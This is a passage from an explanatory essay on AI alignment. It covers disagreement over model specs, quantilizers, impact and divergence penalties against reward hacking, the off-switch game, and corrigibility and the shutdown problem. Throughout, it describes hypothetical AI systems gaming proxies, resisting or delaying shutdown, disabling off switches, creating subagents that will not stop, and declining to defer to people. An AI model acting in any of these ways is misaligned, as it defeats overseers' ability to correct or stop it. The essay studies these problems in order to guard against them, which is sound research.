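The company's document approximates what people want, the second model's interpretation approximates the document, and the reward approximates that interpretation. Training therefore still optimises a proxy, and over-optimisation can affect this reward as it affects any other reward model. The quality of the proxy depends partly on whether the document gives clear guidance and whether different judges interpret it the same way.

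### Three hundred thousand difficult requests

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for cases in which such documents give poor guidance. They started with a list of 3,307 values that Claude had expressed in real conversations, drew 150,000 random pairs, and had language models write requests that set the two values in each pair against each other. In one request, a user about to address his company's board wants a paragraph promising, without any caveats, that moving to the cloud will save 50 per cent on IT costs. The team also made versions in which the user strongly favours one of the values. This gave over 410,000 requests, from which they selected 300,000 that differed enough from one another.

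Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. For each request, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale from 0, for an answer that strongly opposes a value, to 6, for one that strongly favours it, and an automated process placed every answer on the scale. The researchers measured disagreement by

D = the larger of SD(scores on value 1) and SD(scores on value 2)

where SD is the standard deviation across the models. They counted a D of at least 1.5 as high. For example, D is 1.5 if half the models score 5 on a value, the other half score 2, and they disagree less about the other value. At least two models disagreed significantly on more than 220,000 of the requests, and more than 70,000 produced substantial disagreement across most of the models.

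The researchers designed the requests to be difficult, so these rates don't describe everyday use. The companies also train their models on different documents, so Claude and Grok can disagree even if neither document is faulty. A comparison of five OpenAI models, all trained to follow the Model Spec, gives better evidence. Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each read the 2025 version of the Spec and judged whether the answers complied, and the majority decided. This table counts answers that the judges found ambiguous as failures.

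| Sample of 1,000 requests | All five models comply | At least one fails | All five fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn from all requests | 76.1% | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among OpenAI's five models | 17.9% | 82.1% | 5.1% |

The last column is the most informative because if five models give very different answers, at least one should be acceptable, unless the document allows none. In a further sample, all five failed on 9.7 per cent of the requests with the most disagreement and on 0.7 per cent of those with the least. When Zhang and colleagues read such cases, they found principles that contradicted each other and wording that allowed several interpretations. The percentages alone would not show that the document is at fault, since five models from one company may share a flaw and the judges may be too strict.

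The judges often disagreed with one another. Any two of them agreed about 70 per cent of the time, and their Fleiss' kappa was 0.42, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This implies that they would have agreed about half the time by chance. Under the majority rule, all five models failed on 9.7 per cent of the high-disagreement requests, but the figure rises to 49.4 per cent if one judge's objection is enough to fail an answer. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to different readings of the same principles. A developer who used one of these judge models to produce rewards would therefore train in that judge's reading of the Spec, at least on hard cases.

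Where the guidance was ambiguous, Claude models also tended to prioritise ethical responsibility, Gemini to prioritise emotional depth, and OpenAI's models and Grok to prioritise efficiency. An objective written in prose therefore leaves part of the decision to tendencies of the model that the objective doesn't specify.

### Could reasoning about a goal improve it?

A more optimistic view is that a machine clever enough to fill such gaps well would have to reason its way towards ethics. Petersen (2016) observes in *Superintelligence as superethical* that even the goal of Bostrom's paper-clip maker is incomplete. It does not settle whether staples count as paper clips, or whether clips 20 nanometres long do, or clips that nobody can ever use because the machine has turned all the paper and all the people into more clips. Programmers could not settle every such case beforehand, so the machine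 would have to learn what its final goal is.

It is hard to see how anything could learn a final goal. If the machine corrects its goal by some further standard, that standard was its real goal, and if it has no further standard, the change is arbitrary. Petersen's answer is *coherence*, how well a set of goals and beliefs fit together. He thinks this standard has enough substance to guide reasoning but is too formal to be a goal itself. People use it to work out what a vague aim such as happiness requires of them.

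Petersen then argues that coherence extends beyond the machine's own goals. An agent that makes plans must treat its future self's goals as continuous with its own. Software can copy and divide itself, so there is no sharp line between a later version of a program and its descendant. Petersen believes the same is true of a program and the people who designed it. To learn what its goal is, the machine would consider why its designers wanted paper clips and conclude that they wanted useful ones. The designers' goals are connected to other people's, so the machine would eventually look for a policy that reconciles everyone's goals. Petersen thinks it is plausible that this search is simply what ethical reasoning is.

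The backward step is the least convincing. MIRI's example of contraception counts against it. Natural selection has no real intentions, but parents do, and people who know exactly what their parents wanted for them often choose something else without being incoherent. Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30 per cent, because several plausible claims must all be true. Six independent claims, each with a probability of 82 per cent, would give that figure. He also makes an exception for goals simple enough to state in full, such as making clips of a given alloy, shape and size. If a machine could become superintelligent while pursuing a goal like that, he writes, "we would still be in serious trouble".

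A system that pursues its own reward signal might fall under that exception, since a number from a grader is about as simple as a goal can be. The stress test is a little discouraging, because the models did not converge when they interpreted vague guidance. However, none was a superintelligence, and nobody had asked them to make their goals coherent. Petersen's argument gives a reason to hope that understanding will improve a machine's goals, but developers could not sensibly rely on a 30 per cent chance.

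### Exact values or reliable restraint

Barnett's objection barely applies to the case for catastrophe in Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to *IABIED Book Review*, they stress that they are not worried about programmers giving an AI a naive or incorrect objective. They argue that developers cannot give a superintelligence a goal of their choosing, because they grow AI systems through training without understanding the result. They compare this to evolution, which selected people for reproducing and gave them a taste for sweet food when sweetness was a sign of calories. People now enjoy sucralose, which has no calories.

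The review also cites a 2022 experiment in which researchers trained an AI to play the game CoinRun, rewarding it for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the AI still ran to the end and rarely collected it. Better specifications do not fix this kind of fault, because the researchers had specified the right objective and the AI learned the wrong one.

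In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith says he thinks the book makes a version of an older assumption, that an AI is safe only if its motives are exactly right. He was about to join Anthropic when he wrote the essay, and was speaking for himself. He grants that current methods may well produce strange motives, and that extreme optimisation of a slightly wrong long-term goal would leave a world of almost no value to people. In a comment that Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky says the book puts little emphasis on the fragility of value because current technology is unlikely to produce goals that close to human values.

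Carlsmith disagrees about what developers need to build. A system trusted to optimise the whole future without correction would need exactly the right values. He would accept one that follows instructions and rejects *rogue* options, such as resisting shutdown or seizing power. Even perfect long-term values would not guarantee that a system rejects these options, because by the usual argument about instrumental goals, it would have a reason to take control to carry those values out.

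He thinks restraint leaves more room for error because a system only has to recognise bad actions, not find the best possible world. Suppose one AI refuses to lie because it is attached to honesty, and another because it is attached to "schmonesty", an alien concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs elsewhere, perhaps over whether a flattering silence counts as a lie. The second AI is odd but need not be dangerous, just as two people with slightly different ideas of honesty can both be trustworthy. Similarly, an image classifier can reliably recognise unfamiliar cats without sharing people's exact idea of a cat.

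This restraint has to hold against every plan a system finds while searching for ways to finish its task. Suppose an AI has a 99 per cent chance of correctly rejecting each kind of rogue plan, independently of the others. If only three kinds are available, the chance that it accepts at least one is 3 per cent. With a thousand, the chance is over 99.9 per cent. Carlsmith therefore wants developers to limit what a system can do as well as what it aims to do. He also warns that a system that gives a rule too little weight will break it when the stakes are high, while one that gives it too much weight will be useless because it will avoid any action with even the slightest risk of breaking the rule.

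Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a superintelligence would constantly face situations radically unlike its training because it would have more options. Carlsmith finds this plausible but not inevitable. He suggests that developers might increase a system's abilities only in settings where it has no dangerous options, then retrain and retest it at its new level before giving it any. He mainly places his hopes in systems of intermediate ability, which could help people make later ones safe. He still calls it "extremely dangerous" to rely on a smarter-than-human AI to refuse power if its motives are strange.

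Carlsmith is right that nobody has shown that restraint is as fragile as values may be. A small error in a system's idea of honesty does not obviously lead to a takeover, and the book's critics can fairly ask for the missing steps. But his optimism depends on more capable systems following instructions about as reliably as the models of 2025 did, and the attack on Hugging Face was a failure of that restraint.

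### Which steps the objection weakens

Barnett's objection most weakens the first step of the argument, in which the objective only approximates the intended values. Crude omissions like the one that ruined Wiener's factory owner are now much easier to avoid, because a model can supply most of what a person forgets to say. Better understanding does less to fix the remaining problems, which are values that people have not settled, principles that conflict, and differences between a document and the reward that training derives from it.

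The third step, that the highest score lies where the objective differs from human values, is weaker for a system that uses its understanding of people to interpret a request. It is not much weaker for a system that searches hard for whatever a grader will approve, even if the grader understands people well. The fourth step, about large and irreversible effects, hardly changes, because an AI that understands people can also predict when they would switch it off and what they would fail to notice.

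Planning ahead, the fifth step, becomes somewhat easier. Before starting a system, developers can ask a language model what the system's objective leaves out, which Wiener's factory owner could not ask his control program. They can trust the answer only as far as they can trust the model to tell the truth.

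## Can a system be built to optimise less?

The railway agent served people well at moderate optimising power but caused a crash at high power, so an obvious remedy is to keep the power moderate. Cross and colleagues draw on their theorems to recommend designs that limit optimisation pressure, because training a system well before releasing it may not be enough.

### Settling for "good enough"

The simplest such design is a *satisficer*, which accepts any option that reaches a set standard. Wiener's factory owner could have asked for a million bottles a year and no more. That would have prevented the unsold stock, but it wouldn't have restricted how the program made the bottles. Buying sand and seizing a neighbour's sand would both meet the target, so a satisficer would use whichever plan its search found first.

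A strict standard can rule out ordinary plans. Suppose the owner asks for a 99.99 per cent chance of producing a million bottles. Normal production might have only a 95 per cent chance, because a strike or a power cut could stop it. To meet the standard, a plan would have to prevent strikes, power cuts and the owner from interrupting production.

MIRI's *New paper* (2015) mentions another objection, that a satisficer might build a maximiser because a maximiser is very good at meeting standards. In each case, extreme plans score well, so a minimum score doesn't exclude them.

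### Choosing at random from the best

Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at MIRI, proposed limiting how unusual an action can be. Her design, the *quantilizer* (2016), works as follows:

1. Take a distribution of actions that people trust, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take each.
2. Rank the actions by the proxy.
3. Keep the highest-ranked actions that together make up a fraction q of the probability.
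4. Choose one of these at random, in proportion to its probability in the trusted distribution.

With q at 100 per cent, the system simply imitates people. As q shrinks towards zero, it becomes a maximiser.

Write γ(a) for the probability of action a in the trusted distribution and P(a) for the probability that the quantilizer chooses it. The quantilizer discards everything outside the top fraction and scales up what remains by 1/q, so P(a) is never more than γ(a)/q. Now let c(a) be the harm that action a does and the proxy misses, counted as zero or more. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

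Σ P(a) × c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ γ(a) × c(a)

so the expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution. The inequality holds for every possible c, so nobody has to know what the hidden harms are.

In the railway example, a crash had a starting probability of one in a million, and the agent wrongly ranked it highest. With q at 1 per cent, the crash takes up 0.000001 of the 0.01 that the quantilizer keeps, so it happens one time in 10,000. The other 9,999 times, both trains go straight, which is what people want most. A maximiser with the same values would cause the crash every time. If the agent had ranked the crash lower, the quantilizer's risk would have been smaller or zero.

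MIRI reports that quantilizing is the best strategy among those that keep harm this low. Any strategy with the same guarantee for every possible harm must keep each action's probability at or below γ(a)/q. It therefore scores highest on the proxy by giving the top-ranked actions the maximum probability and the rest zero, as quantilizing does.

But the allowance also limits good actions. If people find a cure for a disease once in a billion attempts, a quantilizer with q at 1 per cent finds it at most once in ten million. It can reliably perform as well as people do on their best days, which may be well short of what a developer wants from a very capable machine.

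### How small can the fraction be?

A smaller q raises the proxy score and weakens the guarantee. In the earlier example of a flawed scoring program, 1 answer in 100 was a worthless fake with the highest score. A quantilizer that chose among those answers would do this:

| Fraction q | Chance of choosing the fake | Average score | Average worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 6.0 | 7.4 |
| 50% | 2% | 7.0 | 8.8 |
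| 10% | 10% | 7.1 | 8.1 |
| 2% | 50% | 7.5 | 4.5 |
| 1% | 100% | 8.0 | 0 |

The guarantee holds in every row, but in the last one it permits certain failure. A developer who saw only the scores would keep lowering q. *Embedded Agency* warns of this, describing the setting as a knob that seems to improve performance until the system fails, possibly suddenly. (Best-of-N obeys a similar limit, since an answer's chance of being kept is at most N times its chance of being drawn. It too offers little protection once N times the share of fakes approaches 1.)

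Ryan Carey's *When to use quantilization* (2019) treats the choice as a trade-off between the proxy score and the guaranteed limit on harm. If true value is the proxy score minus hidden harm, a quantilizer guarantees at least

average proxy score in the top fraction q − (average hidden harm in the trusted distribution) / q

Suppose proxy scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the hidden harm of people's actions averages 0.005. The guarantee is highest, at 0.90, when q is 10 per cent. With q at 1 per cent it falls to 0.495, the same as imitating people would guarantee. The best q therefore depends on the average hidden harm, and *Embedded Agency* asks how anyone would estimate that harm.

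### Where the guarantee runs out

A quantilizer's guarantee may not limit harms that are common in ordinary human conduct. If people's actions do a certain kind of damage 2 per cent of the time, a quantilizer with q at 1 per cent has a limit of 200 per cent on the probability of that damage, which is no limit. MIRI adds that quantilizers behave poorly where ordinary actions tend to turn out either very well or very badly. People's bold decisions might do great harm half the time and great good the other half, so they look harmless on average. The guarantee allows the harm to grow by a factor of 1/q even if the good does not.

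A quantilizer also needs a starting distribution in which dangerous outcomes are rare. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) considers a quantilizer whose starting distribution gives every outcome the same probability. Suppose it controls the robot that could end up at a charger, where staff switch it off, or in one of three rooms. Averaged over all the orders in which it might rank the four endings, it avoids the charger three times out of four, exactly as often as a maximiser does. Randomness gives no protection here because escaping shutdown is not unusual under the starting distribution.

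Long sequences of choices are a worse problem. Suppose a laboratory system orders chemicals one at a time, and two of them are harmless alone but explode if mixed. People order each with a probability of one in 1,000, independently, so they order both one time in a million. If the system quantilizes each order separately with q at 1 per cent, each probability could rise 100-fold, the most that q allows, to one in ten. The probability of ordering both would then be one in 100, which is 10,000 times higher than for people. If every order does its own separate damage, however, the total expected harm stays within 1/q times the usual amount.

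Quantilizing the whole sequence as a single plan restores the limit of one in 10,000, but the factor of 100 must then cover all the steps together. If it is spread evenly over 1,000 steps, the system can make its preferred choice less than half a per cent likelier than usual at each step. A system that works for months under such a limit would do hardly better than the people it copies.

The sources differ on whether a quantilizer would hand its work to a maximiser. MIRI says it would avoid doing so if that would be bizarre under the trusted distribution. *Embedded Agency* objects that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve its method when it improves itself or builds new agents. The guarantee does cover delegation, so if people would build a dangerous maximiser one time in a million, a quantilizer with q at 1 per cent does so at most one time in 10,000. This offers less protection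 if programmers routinely set up AI agents, because delegation is then an ordinary action. LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

### Leaving the rest of the world alone

Developers could instead limit what a system changes. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, optimisation is safe if the system keeps everything its objective leaves out at its starting level. In their example of a recommendation website, a system that has to hold diversity and well-being constant can raise revenue and engagement quality only from 3 to about 3.7 each before it runs out of resources. Utility rises from 18 to 19.5, half a point below the best possible, and stays there. Without the restriction, it ended at 14.1.

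To prove this, let the proxy be the utility function U with the uncounted attributes fixed at their starting values. As long as those attributes stay fixed, the proxy equals U, so any gain in one is a gain in the other. The proxy must also give the attributes it counts the same weight that people do, because holding well-being constant does not correct an objective that overvalues revenue.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell admit that it is difficult to make a system avoid affecting a "presumably large and unknown set of attributes". Listing them all would be much of the work of writing a complete objective, although a list of things to leave alone does not need to include how much each one matters. Researchers have therefore tried to limit change in general. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a 2017 proposal by Armstrong and Levinstein to penalise a system according to how far the likely states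 of the world differ from what they would have been if the system had never existed.

A penalty on a system's impact needs a measure of how much the system changes the world, and that measure is another proxy. One that counted how much matter moves would penalise building a hospital but barely penalise sending a short message that starts a run on a bank. The penalty also applies to good effects, since a patient who recovers goes on to change many things. If the penalty is heavy, the system does almost nothing, but if it is light, some harmful plans will still score better than doing nothing.

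Holding things constant also blocks trades that people would welcome. To solve this, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell change the objective repeatedly. In each round, people pick the two attributes for which a small increase adds the most and the least value relative to the resources it uses, and the system adjusts only those two. In the website example, utility rises from 18 to 19.5, 19.97, 19.99 and finally 20. Under their assumptions about the shape of preferences and resource limits, the process always approaches the best state if people can judge every attribute in every round and the system accepts each new objective.

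### Stopping before the proxy turns

Maier and colleagues propose stopping optimisation early, which requires a way to choose when to stop. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) calculate a stopping point from an estimate of how wrong the proxy might be.

A system's *occupancy measure* records how often it reaches each state and takes each action there, with later steps counting for less. This makes each possible behaviour a point in a space, and each reward function a direction in it. If the proxy and the true reward point less than 90 degrees apart, moving in the proxy's direction increases both. But the possible behaviours fill a solid with flat faces. When training reaches a face, it has to continue along that face, and the new direction may reduce the true reward.

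Let θ be the largest angle that could separate the proxy from the true reward, and φ the angle between the proxy and the direction in which training is moving. Further training is certain to help only while φ + θ is below 90 degrees, or in other words while cos φ is greater than sin θ. Developers can calculate cos φ from the rate at which the proxy is improving, so the rule is to stop when

(gain in proxy reward) / (change in behaviour) < sin θ × (size of the proxy reward)

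Training stops when this rate falls below 50 per cent of its highest possible value if the proxy could be off by 30 degrees, or below 17 per cent if it could be off by 10 degrees.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small artificial worlds, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, with randomly generated rewards and proxies at various distances from them. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of about 30,000 cases without the rule, and in none with it. But stopping early lost an average of between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward, depending on the size and type of world. The rule stops optimisation as soon as any true reward within the angle θ might fall, even though most of them would still be rising. In the four-fifths of cases where the true reward never fell, stopping early could not have helped.

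Setting θ too high only makes training stop too soon, but setting it too low removes the guarantee, and at worst the result is as bad as with no stopping rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from expert judgements or from how much data went into the proxy. They recommend the method mainly where avoiding over-optimisation is essential. The method would be hard to apply to a large system, because estimating the system's occupancy measure could take a lot of computation and give noisy results.

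### Charging for unfamiliar behaviour

The KL penalty on a model's departures from its original behaviour penalises rare extremes so lightly that heavy-tailed errors can make it ineffective. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) propose a stronger penalty. They start from a *base policy*, a known way of behaving, such as ordinary human driving. They call a proxy reasonable if it correlates with the true reward under the base policy, and they say reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under the base policy.

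Their penalty compares occupancy measures, so it depends on where the system ends up as well as on each action. If a program gives a diabetic patient slightly less insulin than usual every time, each dose is close to normal practice, but the patient's glucose can end up far outside the healthy range. They also replace KL divergence with the *χ² divergence* (chi-squared). When the system does something 1,000 times as often as the base policy, each occurrence adds about 7 to the KL divergence and 999 to the χ² divergence, before weighting by how often the system does it.

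With r for the correlation and all gains in standard deviations under the base policy, they prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

For example, suppose the system gains 0.8 on the proxy with a χ² divergence of 1. If r is 0.9, the true gain is at least 0.40. If r is 0.5, the formula gives −0.13, so it no longer guarantees any improvement. The right strength for the penalty therefore depends on r. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds on this framework, explains that a system with a weakly correlated proxy should stay closer to the base policy.

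Laidlaw and colleagues tried this in versions of the traffic, pandemic and insulin simulations that Pan and colleagues had used. They also tested a language model, with a larger reward model in place of the true reward, and a tomato-watering robot that can stand in a sprinkler where all the plants appear watered. The table gives the median true reward with each penalty at its best strength. Higher is better, and the traffic and insulin figures are in thousands.

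| Task | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Not tried |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

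Optimising the proxy without a penalty produced a policy worse than the base policy in every task. With the χ² penalty, the resulting policy was better than the base policy every time. In the traffic and insulin tasks, it achieved about 85 per cent of the gain from training on the true reward, but in the pandemic task it achieved only 11 per cent. A good pandemic policy may be very different from the base policy, in which case a penalty on unfamiliar behaviour prevents improvement as well as harm.

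These results slightly overstate how well all the penalties work, because Laidlaw and colleagues found each one's best strength by comparing true rewards, which a developer who has only a proxy cannot do. However, the χ² and occupancy penalties worked over a wider range of strengths, so a rough guess at their strength might be good enough.

A developer would also have to estimate r by judging a sample of ordinary behaviour. That is easier than judging the strange behaviour a maximiser might find, but a sample can miss rare disasters. Suppose the base policy causes a disaster one time in a million, and the disaster is a million times as bad as the ordinary variation in true reward. This possibility raises the standard deviation of the true reward about a thousandfold, so if the proxy doesn't register the disaster, the true value of r is close to zero. A developer whose sample missed the disaster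 would overestimate r and set too weak a penalty.

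## How can people stay able to correct a wrong objective?

A system that optimises less can still have a wrong objective, and at some point people will want to change the objective or switch the system off. The program in Wiener's factory has no uncertainty built into its goal of making more bottles, so it can only treat the owner's attempt to stop it as a mistake. Some researchers hope to change this by making systems uncertain about what people want, so that an attempt to switch them off gives them evidence of it. Others try to design systems that accept correction whatever their objective is.

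### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study a robot that tries to maximise a person's utility without knowing exactly what it is. The robot is considering one action, which is worth U to the person. It has three choices:

- *Act* without asking, which yields U.
- *Switch itself off*, which yields 0.
- *Defer*, by telling the person its plan and waiting. This yields U if she lets it go ahead and 0 if she switches it off.

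*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) treats U as a random draw by "Nature", which the person knows and the robot doesn't.

Suppose a robot thinks an action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting yields 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average. If the robot defers to a person who judges correctly, the person will allow the action if it is good and stop it if it is bad. Stopping it yields 0, so deferring yields 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 on average. The robot does better by deferring even though the action is probably good.

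Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person always judges correctly, deferring is never worse than the other two choices. It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action might be good and might be bad. The advantage over the best alternative is the smaller of two amounts:

P(U > 0) × average gain if U > 0  and  P(U < 0) × average loss if U < 0

Here these are 8 and 4, so deferring is better by 4.

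People make mistakes, however. If the person errs with probability e in either case, she sometimes blocks the good action and sometimes allows the bad one. Deferring then yields

0.8 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.2 × e × 20 = 8 − 12e

which falls to 4 when e is one in three. A person who errs more often than that is no longer worth asking, by the robot's reckoning.

Mistakes do less damage if people make fewer of them when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this by making the probability that the person allows the action 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β)), where a larger β means a less reliable person (and e is now the mathematical constant). With β at 10, she blocks the good action 27 per cent of the time and allows the bad one 12 per cent of the time. Deferring still yields about 5.4, more than acting. When the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage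 of deferring is

σ² × (average rate at which her willingness to allow the action rises with U) − |μ| × (probability that she overrules the robot's best guess)

The first term is what the robot gains because her interventions aren't random, and the second is what it would expect to lose if they were.

A robot that is certain of U gains nothing from her judgement. If it is sure the action is worth 4, deferring yields 4 × (1 − e), where e is her chance of error, so deferring is worse whenever she might be wrong. Sometimes a robot is right not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. But a program that is sure of a wrong objective will also refuse to defer to its owner, even when she is right to switch it off.

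Uncertainty helps only if the robot also believes that the person's decision depends on what the action is worth to her. If it thinks the switch turns it off at random one time in five, deferring yields only 0.8 × 4 = 3.2. In most reinforcement learning, a system that is unsure of its reward acts as if the average reward were certain, because it has no way to learn more about it.

### Machines that learn what people want

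Stuart Russell, one of the paper's authors, has based a general proposal for AI on this idea. A machine would try to satisfy people's preferences instead of pursuing a fixed objective. It would remain unsure what those preferences are and learn about them from people's behaviour. In the formal version, called *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, the machine maximises a reward it cannot observe.

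In Russell's example, a digital assistant called Rob can book an expensive hotel for its user, Alice, or ask her first. If the booking is equally likely to be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, booking outright is worth 10 on average and asking first is worth 18. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) changes the range to between −10 and 90, so that Rob is 90 per cent sure she would like the hotel. Booking outright is then worth 40 on average and asking first is worth 40.5. If Alice's answer is misleading more than about 1.2 per cent of the time, Rob does better by booking without asking.

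Her answer could mislead Rob because the phone line is bad, or because she is lying or deceiving herself. Neth points out that if designers made Rob ignore these possibilities, its poor grasp of human psychology would make it bad at many tasks people want it for.

The incentive to defer thus weakens as a system becomes more confident. This table repeats the calculation for the action worth +10 or −20.

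| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Error rate at which deferring stops being better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 99.9% | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |

A robot that learns quickly can get from the first row to the last with only five independent observations, each three times as likely if the action is good as if it is bad. If its conclusion is correct, this does no harm, because it will do what people want without bothering them. But its conclusion depends on its *prior*, the probabilities it gave to different human preferences before it learned anything. Suppose the designers of a bottle factory's program let it consider many trade-offs between profit and the workers' rest, but none in which the river matters. More evidence will make it confident of whichever of those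 trade-offs fits best. When the owner later tries to stop it from polluting the river, it will conclude that he has made an error.

Neth therefore argues that the off-switch game does not solve the problem it was meant to solve. The game was attractive because nobody would have to write down the right reward function, but a system that accounts for misleading signals needs a good prior, which is presumably just as hard to write down. He gives Russell's example of a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. A system confident enough in the plan might carry it out without asking.

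Designers could deliberately keep a system unsure of its objective, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found in simulations that a robot produced the most value when it was exactly as uncertain as the evidence warranted. Adding uncertainty strengthened its incentive to defer to the user but made it less useful, especially when it had more actions to choose from. The researchers also acknowledge that their model makes the person's decision the robot's only source of information. A robot with other sources might disable its off switch, learn what it needs elsewhere, and then decide for itself.

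### Asking is not the same as obeying

A system can take a person's opinion into account and still not do what she says. Suppose the person in the first example errs 40 per cent of the time. Deferring to her is then worth 3.2 on average, less than acting. If she says no, the robot's confidence that the action is good falls from 80 to 73 per cent, but acting is still worth 1.8 on average, so the robot would go ahead anyway.

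Some AI systems might choose to act without human feedback. The off-switch result resembles a 1967 theorem by the statistician I. J. Good, which states that free information never makes a decision worse on average, by the decision-maker's own estimate. Neth points out that the theorem assumes an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs by the rules of probability. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may refuse free information because it might be misleading. Exact updating is also computationally intractable in general, so a realistic agent should expect to make mistakes sometimes. Neth shows that any chance of such a mistake makes it rational to refuse free information in some situations.

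These objections mean that deference is not guaranteed, but they do not show how often a system would refuse. Neth thinks the chance of refusal is substantial, because people often send misleading signals about what they want. He adds that a single refusal could be catastrophic if its effects were irreversible. But some refusals are sensible, as in the toddler example. The implications for current language models are less clear because, as Neth notes, nothing in their architecture obviously corresponds to maximising expected utility.

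### Corrigibility and the shutdown button

*Corrigibility* is the property of a system that lets people stop it or change its objective without resisting or manipulating them. Nate Soares and colleagues introduced the term in a 2015 paper. As *Revisiting the shutdown problem* summarises their definition, a corrigible system:

1. tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off;
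2. does not try to manipulate or deceive them;
3. tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break;
4. preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down as it changes.

A robot in the off-switch game accepts correction because it thinks the person may be right. Soares and colleagues wanted a system that would accept correction even if it were sure the person was wrong. Their simple design gives the system a second objective that rewards it for shutting down once someone presses a button.

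It is hard to decide how large a reward the program should get for shutting down. Suppose the factory's program could make another nine million bottles by staying on, earning one point for each. If shutting down earns it less than nine million points, it will try to stop the owner from pressing the button. If shutting down earns more, it will try to get the button pressed. The designers could adjust the reward so that both options are always worth exactly the same, which would make the program indifferent between them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report that this kind of indifference was the best result Soares and colleagues found for such a design.

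Indifference doesn't meet the last two conditions. If the button breaks, an indifferent program has no reason to give up even one bottle to repair it. It also has no reason to build the button into any other programs it creates. *Human Control* (2023) accounts for these subagents by distinguishing a system's decision to obey a shutdown request from the shutdown itself, which requires all of its subagents to stop as well. A system may obey and still fail to shut down because it has already created subagents that won't stop.

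### Caring about the work but not about its length

Elliott Thornley, in *The shutdown problem* (2024), asks for an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves that agents that meet some innocent-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the press, even when they must give something up to do so. Under one set of conditions, an agent reliably tries to prevent the press if it prefers what it expects to happen without it, and tries to cause the press if it prefers what it expects to happen afterward. *The Law of Stop* (2026) observes that the qualities that make an agent useful, such as patience and the ability to tell better options from worse ones, can strengthen the incentive to prevent or cause the press.

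An agent would be useless if it were indifferent between shutting down early and running longer, whatever it achieved in each case. Suppose the agent collects coins. It would be indifferent between a short run with one coin and a long run with one coin, and also between that short run and a long run with two coins. If its preferences are consistent, it must then be indifferent between one coin and two on a long run, so it has no reason to collect the second.

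Thornley avoids this by giving up completeness. His agents have preferences only between runs of the same length, so they prefer two coins to one on a long run but have no preference between a long run and a short one. This is like the choice between Chang's two careers, except that a designer would leave this one unsettled on purpose.

Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) tried to train such agents, as *Revisiting the shutdown problem* describes. The agents moved around small grids collecting coins, and could make a run last longer by moving onto a button. The researchers scored them on *usefulness*, meaning how close they came to collecting the most coins possible in a run of the length they got, and on

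neutrality = −Σ P(length) × log₂ P(length)

which is highest when an agent makes every possible length equally likely. With two possible lengths, the maximum is 1. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both measures.

David Thorstad objects in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that neutrality about run length makes agents perform badly when a longer run is worth more. If a short run offers one coin and a long run offers 100, an ordinary agent always takes the long run. A neutral agent takes it half the time and collects 50.5 coins on average, yet still gets a perfect score on Cullen and colleagues' measure of usefulness, which they acknowledge differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense. It also delays its own shutdown in half of its runs. The hope must be that in the real world, where resisting people usually takes effort or resources, an agent with no preference for longer runs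 will not resist.

Two other proposals change how much the system values shutdown. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) adds shutdown instructions to a version of the off-switch game, in which the robot can defer to the person, block its own shutdown, or cause it. With non-Archimedean utilities, no amount of one good can make up for the loss of another. They would stop the factory program from accepting a penalty of a billion bottles in order to make two billion more. But giving obedience infinite weight could make a system too cautious to be useful, the problem Carlsmith raised.

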